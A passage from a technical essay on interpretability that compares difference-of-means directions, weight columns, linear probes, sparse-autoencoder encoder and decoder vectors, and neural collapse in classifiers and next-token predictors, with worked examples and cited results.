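The most direct remedy is to compare inputs that differ in only one feature. In the bag-of-words autoencoder, we can take any passage and switch the "Christmas" input from 0 to 1. The hidden layer changes by exactly the Christmas column, whatever else the passage contains, so one pair is enough to recover that column.

Contrast pairs are also standard practice for language models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes methods that use one pair and methods that average over many, and uses the latter. But an experimenter can edit only the text, and can't change one feature of the activation in isolation. If the word "Christmas" also activates the model's winter feature, adding the word will add the winter direction too. Pairing removes coincidental correlations in the data, but not correlations that the network's own computation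 creates.

Many datasets contain no natural pairs. Hiramatsu and colleagues match each activation from the positive set with the most similar one from the negative set. This can cancel much of the shared context, but the matched activations may still differ in features other than the intended one. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes another common heuristic for unpaired data, subtracting the average over the whole dataset from the positive average. The result differs from the difference of means only in length, so it still includes any features that occur together with the intended one.

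Balancing the groups helps, and they don't need to match on every combination of companions. Each companion only needs to be equally common in both groups, because the covariance formula contains only each companion's covariance with the feature. For image classifiers, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the samples for a concept vector from one class, so that the class's defining features don't enter the difference.

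When the groups being compared are badly unbalanced, the difference between their means can represent a different feature from the intended one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that decides whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, the model's successes are almost exactly the cases where it answers "contradiction". Subtracting the mean activation for failures from the mean for successes therefore gives a direction for that answer rather than for better reasoning. The paper's remedies include balancing successes and failures across the classes.

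Balancing had mixed results in *The Geometry of Truth*. In its statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with how probable the model finds the text. In the same statements with "not", the correlation is −0.63, so combining the two sets should offset much of the "probable text" direction. Adding the negated statements increased the difference of means' effect in getting LLaMA-2-13B to treat false statements as true from 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 would match true statements. But when the researchers combined "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones, the effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26, although the combination improved accuracy on other datasets. We can't tell from either result whether balancing brought the direction closer to a truth column, because no such column is known. The statements are also all uncontroversial, so the data can't be used to separate "true" from "commonly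 believed".

Balancing also requires knowing which other features occur with the target feature. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of means can encode topic, style or length, and that hidden imbalances can survive explicit balancing. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) deleted all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia's word statistics and computed word vectors from what remained. The months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too. For the same reason, balancing "Christmas" against the names of the months would probably leave a large winter component in the estimate.

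### Regression on all the features

If all the features are known, regression can undo every correlation at once. Instead of subtracting averages for one feature at a time, we predict the activation from the whole list of feature values. The least-squares coefficients are

Cov(*h*, *f*) *C*⁻¹ = *WCC*⁻¹ = *W*.

The inverse cancels the covariance matrix, and regression recovers every column exactly. It works for the ReLU autoencoder as well, since the hidden layer is still *Wf*. The sample must contain enough variety for *C* to have an inverse, which for 10,000 words means at least 10,001 passages. (A linear probe solves the reverse problem.)

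Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Any feature the researcher leaves out biases the estimated columns, in proportion to how well the included features predict it. If the activations also contain noise, strong correlations between features magnify its effect on the estimates. For two features with a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated column is about ten times what it would be if the features were independent.

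Erogullari and colleagues need labels only for the concepts they want to separate. They adjust the concept vectors by penalizing them for not being perpendicular to each other. On the faces, the adjusted vectors were almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well, although the separation got worse for some attributes, such as "young". Too strong a penalty ruined the separation. In the timestamp experiment, the adjusted vector removed the shortcut and harmed accuracy on clean images much less than the original vector did.

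Making the differences of means perpendicular recovers the weight columns only if the columns were perpendicular to begin with. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5, and their differences of means are rotated apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular. If the columns are also perpendicular, the cosine between each difference of means and its column rises from 0.89 to 1. If the columns have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the same rotation lowers that match from 0.98 to 0.89. In a crowded layer, the network has little room to separate features and training places related columns close together, so the rotation could separate directions that should stay close.

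### Which vector is "the feature"?

When features nearly always occur together, what a feature's name refers to can depend on the method used to find its direction. Suppose two features have perpendicular weight columns of equal length, and each feature is 95 percentage points more common when the other is present. Their differences of means have a cosine of 0.999 with each other, but each has a cosine of only about 0.72 with its own feature's column. A researcher who computed both differences of means would conclude that the network has one direction for the two features, when it actually has two.

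The column has the better claim to the feature's name in that case. It is what the feature adds to the activation when everything else stays fixed, and it doesn't depend on which texts the researcher collects. A difference of means for "Christmas" would change if the researcher replaced encyclopedia articles with shopping advertisements, even though the network stayed the same. (The decoder column of a sparse autoencoder may not settle the matter, because correlated features distort those columns too in the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025).)

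"Beatles" is a harder case because its column alone produces almost no output for the word. Related words contribute positively to that output, so adding the whole difference of means should raise it more than adding the column would. If "the Beatles feature" means whatever makes this autoencoder output "Beatles", then it includes the related words. The difference of means describes the typical state of the layer when the word is present, which is more useful for some purposes, but it is not the contribution of one word.

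A network does not always represent correlated features separately. When Elhage and colleagues' models have room for only one of two correlated features *a* and *b*, they store the combination (*a* + *b*)/√2 and drop the difference between them. The weight columns for *a* and *b* then coincide. Both methods find this shared direction, but even perfect agreement between the methods would not show that it represents *a* alone.

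Only inputs that have one property without the other can distinguish these cases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that language models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. They found a separate direction for each property. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of the request. If the model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one, the difference of means gives a direction for "harmful and refused", and neither word alone describes it accurately.

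## The direction that carries a feature and the direction that reads it best

A feature's *writing direction* is the direction in which activations move when the feature is present. When a text is in French, for example, the activation moves along the French column. The feature's *reading direction* is the direction on which to project activations to estimate the feature's value most accurately. For French, this is often not the French column. Two estimates of a "feature direction" can therefore disagree and both be correct, because one may estimate the writing direction and the other the reading direction.

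| Vector | What it does | Kind of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Column of a small autoencoder | Adds the feature to the hidden layer | Writing |
| Difference of means | Estimates how activations move with a label | Writing |
| Decoder column of a sparse autoencoder | Adds a latent's contribution to the reconstruction | Writing |
| Encoder vector of a sparse autoencoder | Determines how strongly a latent fires | Reading |
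| Trained linear probe | Predicts a label from activations | Reading |
| Class vector in a classifier's last layer | Computes the score of a class | Reading |

### Two columns 60 degrees apart

Two features are enough to show the difference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* illustrates it with "cat" and "happy". Suppose that these features are independent, and that a layer of two numbers stores them in columns of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart:

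*w*_cat = (1, 0)

*w*_happy = (0.5, 0.87).

Since the features are independent, the difference of means for "cat" is (1, 0), the cat column. But projecting an activation onto that column gives the cat value plus half the happy value, so a happy text without a cat gets a reading of 0.5. An exact reading needs a vector *r* whose dot product is 1 with the cat column and 0 with the happy column. The only such vector is

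*r* = (1, −0.58).

It is perpendicular to the happy column and has a cosine of 0.87 with the cat column. More data would not make the two directions match.

The reading direction turns further from the cat column as the two columns get closer. Its cosine with the cat column equals the sine of the angle between the columns, so it falls to 0.5 at 30 degrees and 0.17 at 10 degrees. The vector *r* also gets longer, from 1.15 at 60 degrees to 5.8 at 10 degrees, and reading with it multiplies any noise in the activation by its length. When activations are noisy, the most accurate linear reading therefore uses a direction between *r* and the cat column. For columns 60 degrees apart, if the noise in each direction has the same variance as "happy", this direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the cat column.

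When features occur together, the difference of means changes direction, but *r* doesn't, because it depends only on the columns. If "cat" and "happy" have a correlation of 0.5, *r* still gives the exact cat value, but its cosine with the difference of means is only 0.65. More generally, a probe can read every feature exactly, however often the features occur together, if there is no noise and the columns are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. The probe for a feature still doesn't point along that feature's column unless the column is perpendicular to all the others.

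With more features than dimensions, no linear reading is exact for every input, but the direction that reads a feature best can still be the one that carries it. In the pentagon of five equally common, independent features, the best linear reading direction for each feature is its own column because the activations vary equally in every direction. Even so, projecting onto that column recovers only 40% of the feature's variance. If feature 2 becomes more common, appearing in half of all inputs, the activations vary more along *w*₂. The best reading direction for feature 1 then turns about 7 degrees away from *w*₁, while the difference of means still points exactly along *w*₁.

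### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguished a *filter*, which extracts a signal from the sensors, from a *pattern*, which describes how the signal appears across them. Suppose electrode A records a brain signal plus electrical noise, and electrode B records only the same noise. Subtracting B from A recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal reaches only A. Someone who took the filter to show where the signal appears would wrongly conclude that it reaches B.

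Which vector is more useful depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where the signal comes from, while a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs a filter that reads the signal accurately.

Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's classifications. For a single filter *w* applied to activations *h*, the formula is

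pattern = Cov(*h*) *w* / Var(*w*ᵀ*h*).

Here Cov(*h*) is the matrix of covariances between the numbers in the activation. Dividing by the variance of the filter's output changes only the pattern's length.

We can check the formula on the two features 60 degrees apart. If they are independent and equally common, multiplying *r* by the covariance matrix adds the two columns, each weighted by its dot product with *r*. The weights are 1 for the cat column and 0 for the happy column, so the result points along the cat column. But the formula doesn't turn every filter into a writing direction. If we use the cat column as the filter, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the result has a cosine of only 0.94 with the cat column.

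Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, apply the same distinction to image networks. They describe an image patch's activation as a signal direction times the strength of a concept, plus a "distractor" direction times an unrelated quantity. A good filter is perpendicular to the distractor direction. They estimate the signal direction as the covariance of the activation with the concept's strength, divided by the variance of that strength. For a label of 0 or 1, this formula gives the difference of means, so the difference of means is the label's pattern. Haufe's formula does not remove the contributions of features that occur together with the label.

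### From the difference of means to a probe

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to build a linear classifier, shows how the difference of means is related to a probe. Let Δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference of means, and let *S* be the average covariance matrix within the two classes. The discriminant's weights are

*w* = *S*⁻¹Δ.

Multiplying Δ by *S*⁻¹ shrinks its parts in directions where activations vary a lot within each class, relative to its parts in directions where they vary less. In the two-feature example, the only variation within a class comes from "happy". If we add a little noise so that *S* has an inverse, multiplying by *S*⁻¹ turns the cat column almost exactly into *r*.

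Applying Haufe's formula to the discriminant always returns the difference of means. If a share *q* of the inputs is positive, the total covariance is *S* + *q*(1 − *q*)ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying it by *w* gives

Cov(*h*) *w* = Δ + *q*(1 − *q*)Δ(Δᵀ*w*) = [1 + *q*(1 − *q*)Δᵀ*w*] Δ.

The expression in square brackets is a number, so the pattern points along Δ. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for balanced classes and note that a least-squares probe has the same direction as the discriminant.

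Fel and colleagues write that the filter and the pattern coincide only if the activations vary equally in every direction. That is the condition for them to coincide for every possible feature. For a single feature, they coincide if Δ lies along a principal component of *S*, because *S*⁻¹ then changes only the length of Δ.

The difference of means, Δ, and the discriminant can easily have a low cosine. Suppose Δ is (3, 1), and activations within a class have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The discriminant then points along (0.03, 1), and its cosine with Δ is 0.34. The class averages are 0.33 standard deviations apart when we project onto Δ, but 1.04 apart when we project onto the discriminant. The averages differ more along the first axis, but the classes are easier to tell apart along the second because activations vary much less there.

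Fel and colleagues place both directions in one family. For any direction, let *R*² be the share of the label's variance that a projection onto it predicts, and let *V* be the variance of the activations along it. The discriminant maximises *R*², and the difference of means maximises *R*² × *V*. Raising *V* to a higher power moves the direction that maximises the product towards the first principal component, which does not depend on the label.

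They tested this family on a classifier of land birds and water birds, in which the background perfectly predicted the kind of bird during training. They penalised the classifier for relying on the background direction. With the discriminant as that direction, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the power of *V* increased and levelled off when it was between 1 and 2, a range that includes the difference of means. This supports using a writing direction to specify what a classifier should ignore, but not the difference of means in particular, since other directions on the plateau did about as well.

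Deleting the two directions also has different effects. If we remove the component along *r* from every activation in the two-feature example, the remainder lies along the happy column and still contains half the cat value. If we remove the component along the cat column instead, no linear probe can recover "cat" from the remainder. Fel and colleagues prove this for any feature that varies independently of everything else in the activation.

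Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, has no such simple formula, and its direction depends on the training settings. We can see why from least squares. With a penalty of strength α on squared weights, the least-squares weights point along (Cov(*h*) + α*I*)⁻¹Δ, where *I* is the identity matrix. A weak penalty gives the discriminant, and a very strong one gives almost exactly the difference of means. A reported cosine between "the probe" and the difference of means therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose.

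### Truth and the mass-mean probe

Later papers on language models, including one by Fel and colleagues, often cite *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, for using a difference of means. Marks and Tegmark motivate the method with an example much like "cat" and "happy". True and false statements form two clouds of activations, and the truth direction runs from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Both clouds are stretched along a second direction, unrelated to truth but not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression fits a boundary between the clouds, and the best boundary runs parallel to the stretch. The probe's weights are therefore perpendicular to the second direction, so they don't point along the truth direction.

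Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the "mass-mean probe", uses the difference between the two centres as its weights. In the example, where the second feature is equally common in both clouds, this gives the truth direction exactly. For classifying new statements from the training distribution, they also give a version that multiplies the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which is the linear discriminant. The name "mass-mean probe" therefore covers both a writing direction and a reading direction, and a paper that uses it needs to specify which.

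The distinction matters for steering because adding a reading direction also changes other features. With two features 60 degrees apart, adding a vector of length 1 along *r* is the same as adding 1.15 times the cat column and subtracting 0.58 times the happy column.

### A comparison of 150 probes

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the three vectors in the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each model 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks and had it reason step by step. They copied the activation at each step into a second run, in which the model had to answer the question immediately. They labeled an activation "recovering" if copying it made the model answer correctly, and "failed" otherwise. For each model and task, they trained a logistic regression at each of three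 layers to distinguish recovering activations from failed ones, for a total of 150 probes.

The difference of means and the probe's pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The probe's weights had a median cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. Still, at the layers that Mehrafarin and Konstas analyse most closely, a probe on average ranked a random recovering activation above a random failed one 84% of the time in LLaMA and 80% in Qwen.

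The cosine of 0.99 is weak evidence that the network uses the difference-of-means direction. For a least-squares probe, it would be exactly 1 for any data and any label, because both vectors come from the same activations and labels, and for logistic regression this equality is only approximate. The low cosines between the probe weights and the difference of means are more informative, since algebra alone doesn't determine them. They show that on real activations, a probe that works well can point in a very different direction from the difference of means.

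Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that the difference of means was more stable than the probe's weights. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and recorded the lowest cosine between any two of the five versions. The median of this lowest cosine was 0.82 for the weights in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so versions trained on entirely separate questions would probably agree less. The comparison doesn't include a weight column. The label records the outcome of an experiment on the model, which the model may not store as a single feature.

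### Encoder vectors and decoder columns

A sparse autoencoder uses one direction, the encoder vector, to read a feature and another, the decoder column, to write it. It computes how strongly a latent fires by projecting the activation onto the latent's encoder vector, adding a constant and, in the standard design, setting negative results to zero. The latent then adds its decoder column to the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend the encoder vector for detecting a concept and the decoder column for specifying one. A difference of means should likewise be compared with the decoder column, since that is the direction that writes the feature.

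The choice between a latent's encoder vector and its decoder column has a large effect on the measured cosine. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, which replicates the work of Bricken and colleagues, reports a median cosine of 0.5 between the two vectors of the same latent. The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on a one-layer language model. The median excludes the roughly 60% of latents that almost never fired. In this autoencoder, even a difference of means that matched a typical decoder column perfectly would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the corresponding encoder vector.

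Later sparse autoencoders show a smaller but still substantial gap. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated more than 600 of them from seven collections. The median angle between encoder vector and decoder column ranged from 24 to 50 degrees across the collections (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64).

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers should use decoder columns to judge whether two latents represent the same thing. One of their arguments is that activations cluster around a common average direction, so an encoder vector close to that direction would make its latent fire on nearly every input. Encoder vectors must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the average, whatever they represent. The median angles to the average were 88 to 93 degrees for encoder vectors and 90 to 94 degrees for decoder columns, so these measurements alone don't show that encoder vectors are the worse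 guide to meaning.

Their other argument is more convincing. Two latents with nearly the same encoder vector fire on the same inputs, so a single latent that adds the sum of their decoder columns could replace both and lower the sparsity penalty. Training therefore discourages duplicate encoder vectors, but the usual objective doesn't directly discourage duplicate decoder columns. In one sparse autoencoder, Zhang and Wang found a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The latents' decoder columns have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

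The decoder's training is a further reason to use it. For given latent values, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, so apart from any limits on their length, the decoder columns approach the least-squares coefficients for predicting the activation from all the latents together. This resembles the regression on all the features, with latents in place of labelled features. It can separate the contributions of latents that fire together, whereas a difference of means mixes them. Whether it separates them correctly depends on how well the latents match the network's own features.

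### What the later layers read

A feature's effect on the network depends on how later layers read it, as well as on its writing direction. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so its incoming weights work as a reading vector. When the feature's value rises by 1, the neuron's input changes by the dot product of those weights with the feature's column. If that product is zero for every later neuron, and no other part of the network responds to the column, the feature has no effect on the output, even if a difference of means shows it clearly. A neuron can also mix features. In the two-feature example, a neuron whose weights point along the cat column would also respond to "happy" at half strength.

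For this reason, Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the two directions in pairs. They use the reading direction to find where in an image a concept is present, and change an activation along the writing direction to see how the network's prediction responds. They multiply a quantity from each direction to calculate how much a concept in one part of an image contributes to the prediction.

A feature has one column in the additive model but can have many readers, so defining it by its reading direction would mean choosing one of them. A researcher's probe is the best reading vector for one labelled dataset, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. Later neurons each have their own weights and may read the feature less accurately or in combination with other features. The column is therefore a more natural standard for a difference of means than a reading direction, even though it describes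 only what the feature adds to the layer.

Readers don't have to resemble columns in the additive model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves this by starting with an almost perpendicular vector for each feature. It then adds a multiple of one extra vector to all of them to make the columns, and the same multiple of a different extra vector to make the readers. If the multiple is 3, each column has a cosine of about 0.1 with its own reader and about 0.9 with every other column. The readings are still accurate when few features are active, because each reader is almost perpendicular to the other features' columns. If the features are independent, each difference of means equals its column. A researcher would then find the differences of means nearly parallel, and might wrongly conclude that the layer didn't distinguish the features.

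This arrangement requires long vectors. If a column and a reader have a dot product of 1, their cosine is 1 divided by the product of their lengths, so a cosine of 0.1 requires that product to be 10. If both lengths are close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, the reader must point almost along the column. Weight penalties and noise both work against long vectors, so they may push the two directions together in real networks, but the proof doesn't show how far.

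The small autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues use the same matrix to write and to read, so they can't show the difference between the two directions. A classifier's last layer is more revealing because the network uses its class vectors to read. Each vector also has a label, so researchers can compare it directly with the average for its class.

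## Classifiers whose weights line up with their class averages

Papyan and colleagues found that, if a classifier is trained long enough, the weight vector for each class converges to the same direction as the average activation of that class, although nothing in the classifier's design requires this. They called the wider pattern neural collapse, and it is the best-documented case in which a trained network's weights match a difference of means.

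### Four changes late in training

A large network often classifies almost every training image correctly well before its training ends. The loss can still fall after that, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, reaches zero only if the network gives every correct class a probability of 1. Papyan and colleagues studied the last layer during this final phase, using datasets with equally many images per class. They found four changes:

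1. The activations for images of one class converge on their class average, so variation within the class vanishes.
2. The class averages, measured from the average over all images (the global mean), become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle.
3. Each class vector comes to point along its own class average, again measured from the global mean. Papyan and colleagues call this self-duality.
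4. The network's answer becomes the class whose average lies nearest to the activation.

The arrangement of the averages is called a simplex. With *C* classes, every pair of averages has a cosine of −1/(*C* − 1), which is the lowest value that all pairs can share. In the toy layer, the arrows for French, dog and question are 120 degrees apart, so they form a simplex for three classes. With ten classes the cosine is −0.11, and with 1,000 classes the averages are almost perpendicular.

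Subtracting the global mean μ_G from a class average μ_c gives a vector parallel to the difference of means. With ten equally common classes, μ_c − μ_G for "dog" is 0.9 times the difference between "dog" and "not dog". The two vectors are parallel even if some classes are more common than others, as long as μ_G is the average over all images. Some researchers instead use the unweighted average of the class averages as μ_G. Then μ_c − μ_G is parallel to a difference of means in which every other class counts equally, however rare it is, and its direction can differ from that of the ordinary difference of means.

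Classes are not independent features, because an image that belongs to one class can't belong to another. When the class averages form a simplex, this dependence doesn't change the difference-of-means direction for a class *c*. The centred averages add up to zero, so the contributions of the other classes add up to a vector on the same line as the centred average of class *c*.

### How close the match is

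Let *W* be the matrix with one class vector per row, and let *M* be the matrix with one centred class average per column. Papyan and colleagues measure self-duality by

‖ *W*ᵀ/‖*W*‖ − *M*/‖*M*‖ ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by it removes differences in overall scale. Both scaled matrices have length 1, so the measure equals 2 − 2 × their cosine. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 2 if the two matrices are unrelated. If the class vectors are all equally long, and the averages are too, this cosine is just the average of the cosines for the individual classes.

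Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs. They did 480 training runs and kept the most accurate network for each of the 21 combinations of family and dataset. The measure fell as training progressed. They plot this result as curves and don't convert it to cosines.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, give final values for a small ResNet trained on FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. Their values appear to be the same distance without the square, because the reductions they report imply a starting point of about 1.41, the distance between perpendicular vectors of length 1. On that reading, the values correspond to the cosines in the last column:

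| Optimiser | How weight decay acts | Final distance | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Through the gradient | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Adam | Through the gradient | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| SGDW | Directly on the weights | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| AdamW | Directly on the weights | 0.78 | 0.70 |

An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to the weights. With SGD or Adam, the class vectors end up within about 20 degrees of the class averages. With the other two optimisers, the angle is about 45 degrees, even though all the networks classify nearly every training image correctly.

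Papers measure this alignment in different ways. Kothapalli's review *Neural Collapse* (2022) multiplies the class vectors by the class averages and compares the products with those of a simplex. Any part of a class vector that is perpendicular to all the averages does not affect these products, so the score can be perfect even when the cosine between a class vector and its class average is well below 1.

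### Why the weights turn towards the averages

Weight decay pulls every class vector towards zero, and the loss pulls it towards whatever improves the predictions. Training settles where the two pulls balance. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, the balance for cross-entropy is

λ*w*_c = the average over all images of (*y*_c − *p*_c)*h*

where *y*_c is 1 for images of class *c* and 0 for others, and *p*_c is the probability that the network gives to class *c*. The class vector is thus a weighted sum of activations. Images of class *c* pull it towards themselves, more strongly the less confident the network is. Other images push it away in proportion to the probability they wrongly give to class *c*.

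Now suppose that variation within classes has vanished, and that the network gives every wrong class the same small probability ε. For an image of class *c*, the correct class then falls short of 1 by (*C* − 1)ε. With equally common classes, the balance becomes

λ*w*_c = (1/*C*)[(*C* − 1)εμ_c − ε × (the sum of the other class averages)] = ε(μ_c − μ_G).

The class vector points exactly along the centred class average. But if the network confuses cats with dogs more often than with lorries, the dog average gets a larger negative weight in the cat vector, and the two directions can differ.

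Papyan and colleagues prove a related result for squared-error loss. For fixed activations, the best class vectors are the centred class averages multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. These vectors are nearly the linear discriminant, a reading direction that usually differs from the difference of means. After collapse, activations vary only between class averages, and in a simplex this variation is equal in every direction the averages span. Multiplying by the inverse changes only the length of the centred averages, so the reading direction and the difference of means coincide.

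Even with no variation within classes, the weights may not line up with the class averages if those averages don't form the simplex. Suppose three equally common classes have no internal variation, but their centred averages are (2, 0), (−1, 0.87) and (−1, −0.87), a simplex stretched to twice its width. The best class vector for the first class still points along its average. For each of the other two classes, the cosine between the best class vector and the average is only 0.84.

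Papyan and colleagues also show that gradient descent on cross-entropy leads to self-duality without weight decay or any other penalty, if the activations have already collapsed to a simplex. But after nearly 3,900 training runs with two architectures, three datasets and six optimisers, Zhao and colleagues concluded that networks need weight decay to approach collapse in a realistic training time.

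Part of the difference between optimisers comes from how they affect the sum of the class vectors. Centred averages sum to zero, so class vectors can match them only if the class vectors also sum to zero. Under cross-entropy, the loss gradients for the class vectors always sum to zero. With SGD, only weight decay therefore changes the sum of the class vectors, shrinking it exponentially. Adam and AdamW rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so the updates no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum settles at a nonzero value in a simplified version of AdamW but eventually goes to zero in a simplified version of Adam.

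If the class vectors don't sum to zero, the cosines can be lower without any effect on the classifier's output, because adding the same vector to every class vector changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average class vector before the comparison removes this effect, but it probably wouldn't remove the whole gap for AdamW, because the class averages in that network were also further from a simplex.

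So far we have treated the activations as fixed, but in a real network they also change during training. A common simplification, which Kothapalli reviews, lets training choose the last-layer activations freely, as if the earlier layers could produce any values. The loss then pulls each activation and its class vector towards each other. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) objects that this theory ignores the data and that its training dynamics differ from those of a real network. The theory can explain why collapse is a good solution for the loss, but not whether a particular network will reach it.

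### Where the match fails

*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training doesn't enforce collapse in practice, and several common conditions work against it. One is class imbalance. According to *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025), when a class's share of the training data falls below a critical threshold, its activations gather near the origin and its class vector converges to a constant that no longer depends on the class. This is a serious problem for networks that learn new classes in successive batches, because the old classes become rare in the training data. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the simplex persists if every batch contains old and new classes in equal proportions.

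Their experiments also show that it matters which images are averaged. If a network rehearses an old class using only a few stored images, its class vector lines up with the average of those images, which may differ from the average of the whole class. The network can then classify all the stored images correctly and still misplace the boundary for the rest of the class. A researcher who computes a difference of means from fresh images therefore compares the class vector with an average that training never used.

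Stopping training early can also prevent alignment, and the loss is a poor guide to how far alignment has progressed. Zhao and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over into the next. Both reached almost the same training loss, but one was much closer to collapse. Tight clustering doesn't guarantee alignment either, because variation within classes tends to level off before the other properties of collapse develop.

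Earlier layers usually have no class vectors to compare with the averages, and the averages describe their activations less well. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* measures the ratio of within-class to between-class variation at each layer in three kinds of image network. During training, this ratio tends to rise in the early layers, moving them away from collapse, and fall in the later ones. The paper also cites work that found simplex-like geometry in several of the final layers, not just the last.

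A simplex of *C* classes needs at least *C* − 1 dimensions. In fewer dimensions, the class averages can at best be spread out evenly, but this alone need not break the alignment. For example, if five class averages form a regular pentagon in two dimensions, and the network's errors have the same symmetry, the contributions to each class vector balance on either side of its average, so the vector still points along the average. The alignment requires classes to be confused with one another symmetrically, which is harder to achieve in too few dimensions when some classes resemble each other more than others.

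### Language models as classifiers of the next word

A language model is also a classifier. Its last layer uses the activation for the text so far to compute a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Each token has its own weight vector, which researchers can compare with the average activation over all the contexts that the token follows.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, made this comparison for small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. They trained 30 architectures for one to ten passes through the data. The models had up to 12 layers, 64 to 1,024 activation dimensions, and up to 205 million parameters. Each of the 29,233 tokens in the vocabulary was a class, so even the widest models had over 28 times as many classes as dimensions.

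The other conditions for collapse were missing too. Token counts were uneven, with a mean of about 16,000 and a standard deviation more than twice that. Contexts were also ambiguous. Over half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", and a comma followed in only three quarters of those. No model can predict the next token with certainty in such a context, so training can't reach zero error. Once the model gives the comma a probability of 0.75 there, the updates that pull the comma's vector towards the context and those that push it away cancel out.

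Wu and Papyan conclude that their models "fail to achieve self-duality". The average cosine between token vectors and centred averages rose with longer training but showed no meaningful trend with model width or depth. Larger models did, however, have less variation within classes, and their predictions agreed more often with the nearest class average. A network can therefore behave increasingly like a nearest-average classifier without its weight vectors lining up with the averages.

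The cosines became more uniform across tokens in wider models but less uniform in deeper ones. Wu and Papyan suggest that uniformity may be a better target than alignment for language models. But uniformity doesn't show that two methods find the same direction, since the cosines could all be low. Their averages also use the unweighted global mean, which counts a rare token as much as "the". A difference of means computed on ordinary text would give common tokens more weight, so its cosine with the token vectors could be higher or lower.

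Later theory suggests that we should not expect exact alignment. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses models wide enough and trained long enough to reach the lowest possible loss. In these models, the activations for different contexts converge to the same direction if the contexts allow the same *set* of next tokens, whatever the probabilities. Suppose only "dog" and "cat" can follow two contexts, with "dog" likely after one and "cat" likely after the other. The two activations still end up pointing the same way, and a smaller perpendicular component encodes the probabilities. Activations therefore cluster by set of possible next tokens rather than by single token, and the average for "dog" mixes all the clusters in which "dog" is possible.

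In the same theory, the pattern of which tokens can follow which contexts determines both the token vectors and the activations. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on this result and finds that the main components of the pattern carry conceptual meaning. Some components are much stronger than others, so activations vary more along some directions than others, as in the stretched simplex. A token's average activation should then lean further towards the strongest components than the token's own vector does. This is an inference from the theory, and the experiments test the theory only on small models. One had four layers, 104 tokens and 128 dimensions, so its tokens were not crowded into too few dimensions as they are in a real language model.

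### Class vectors taken as feature directions

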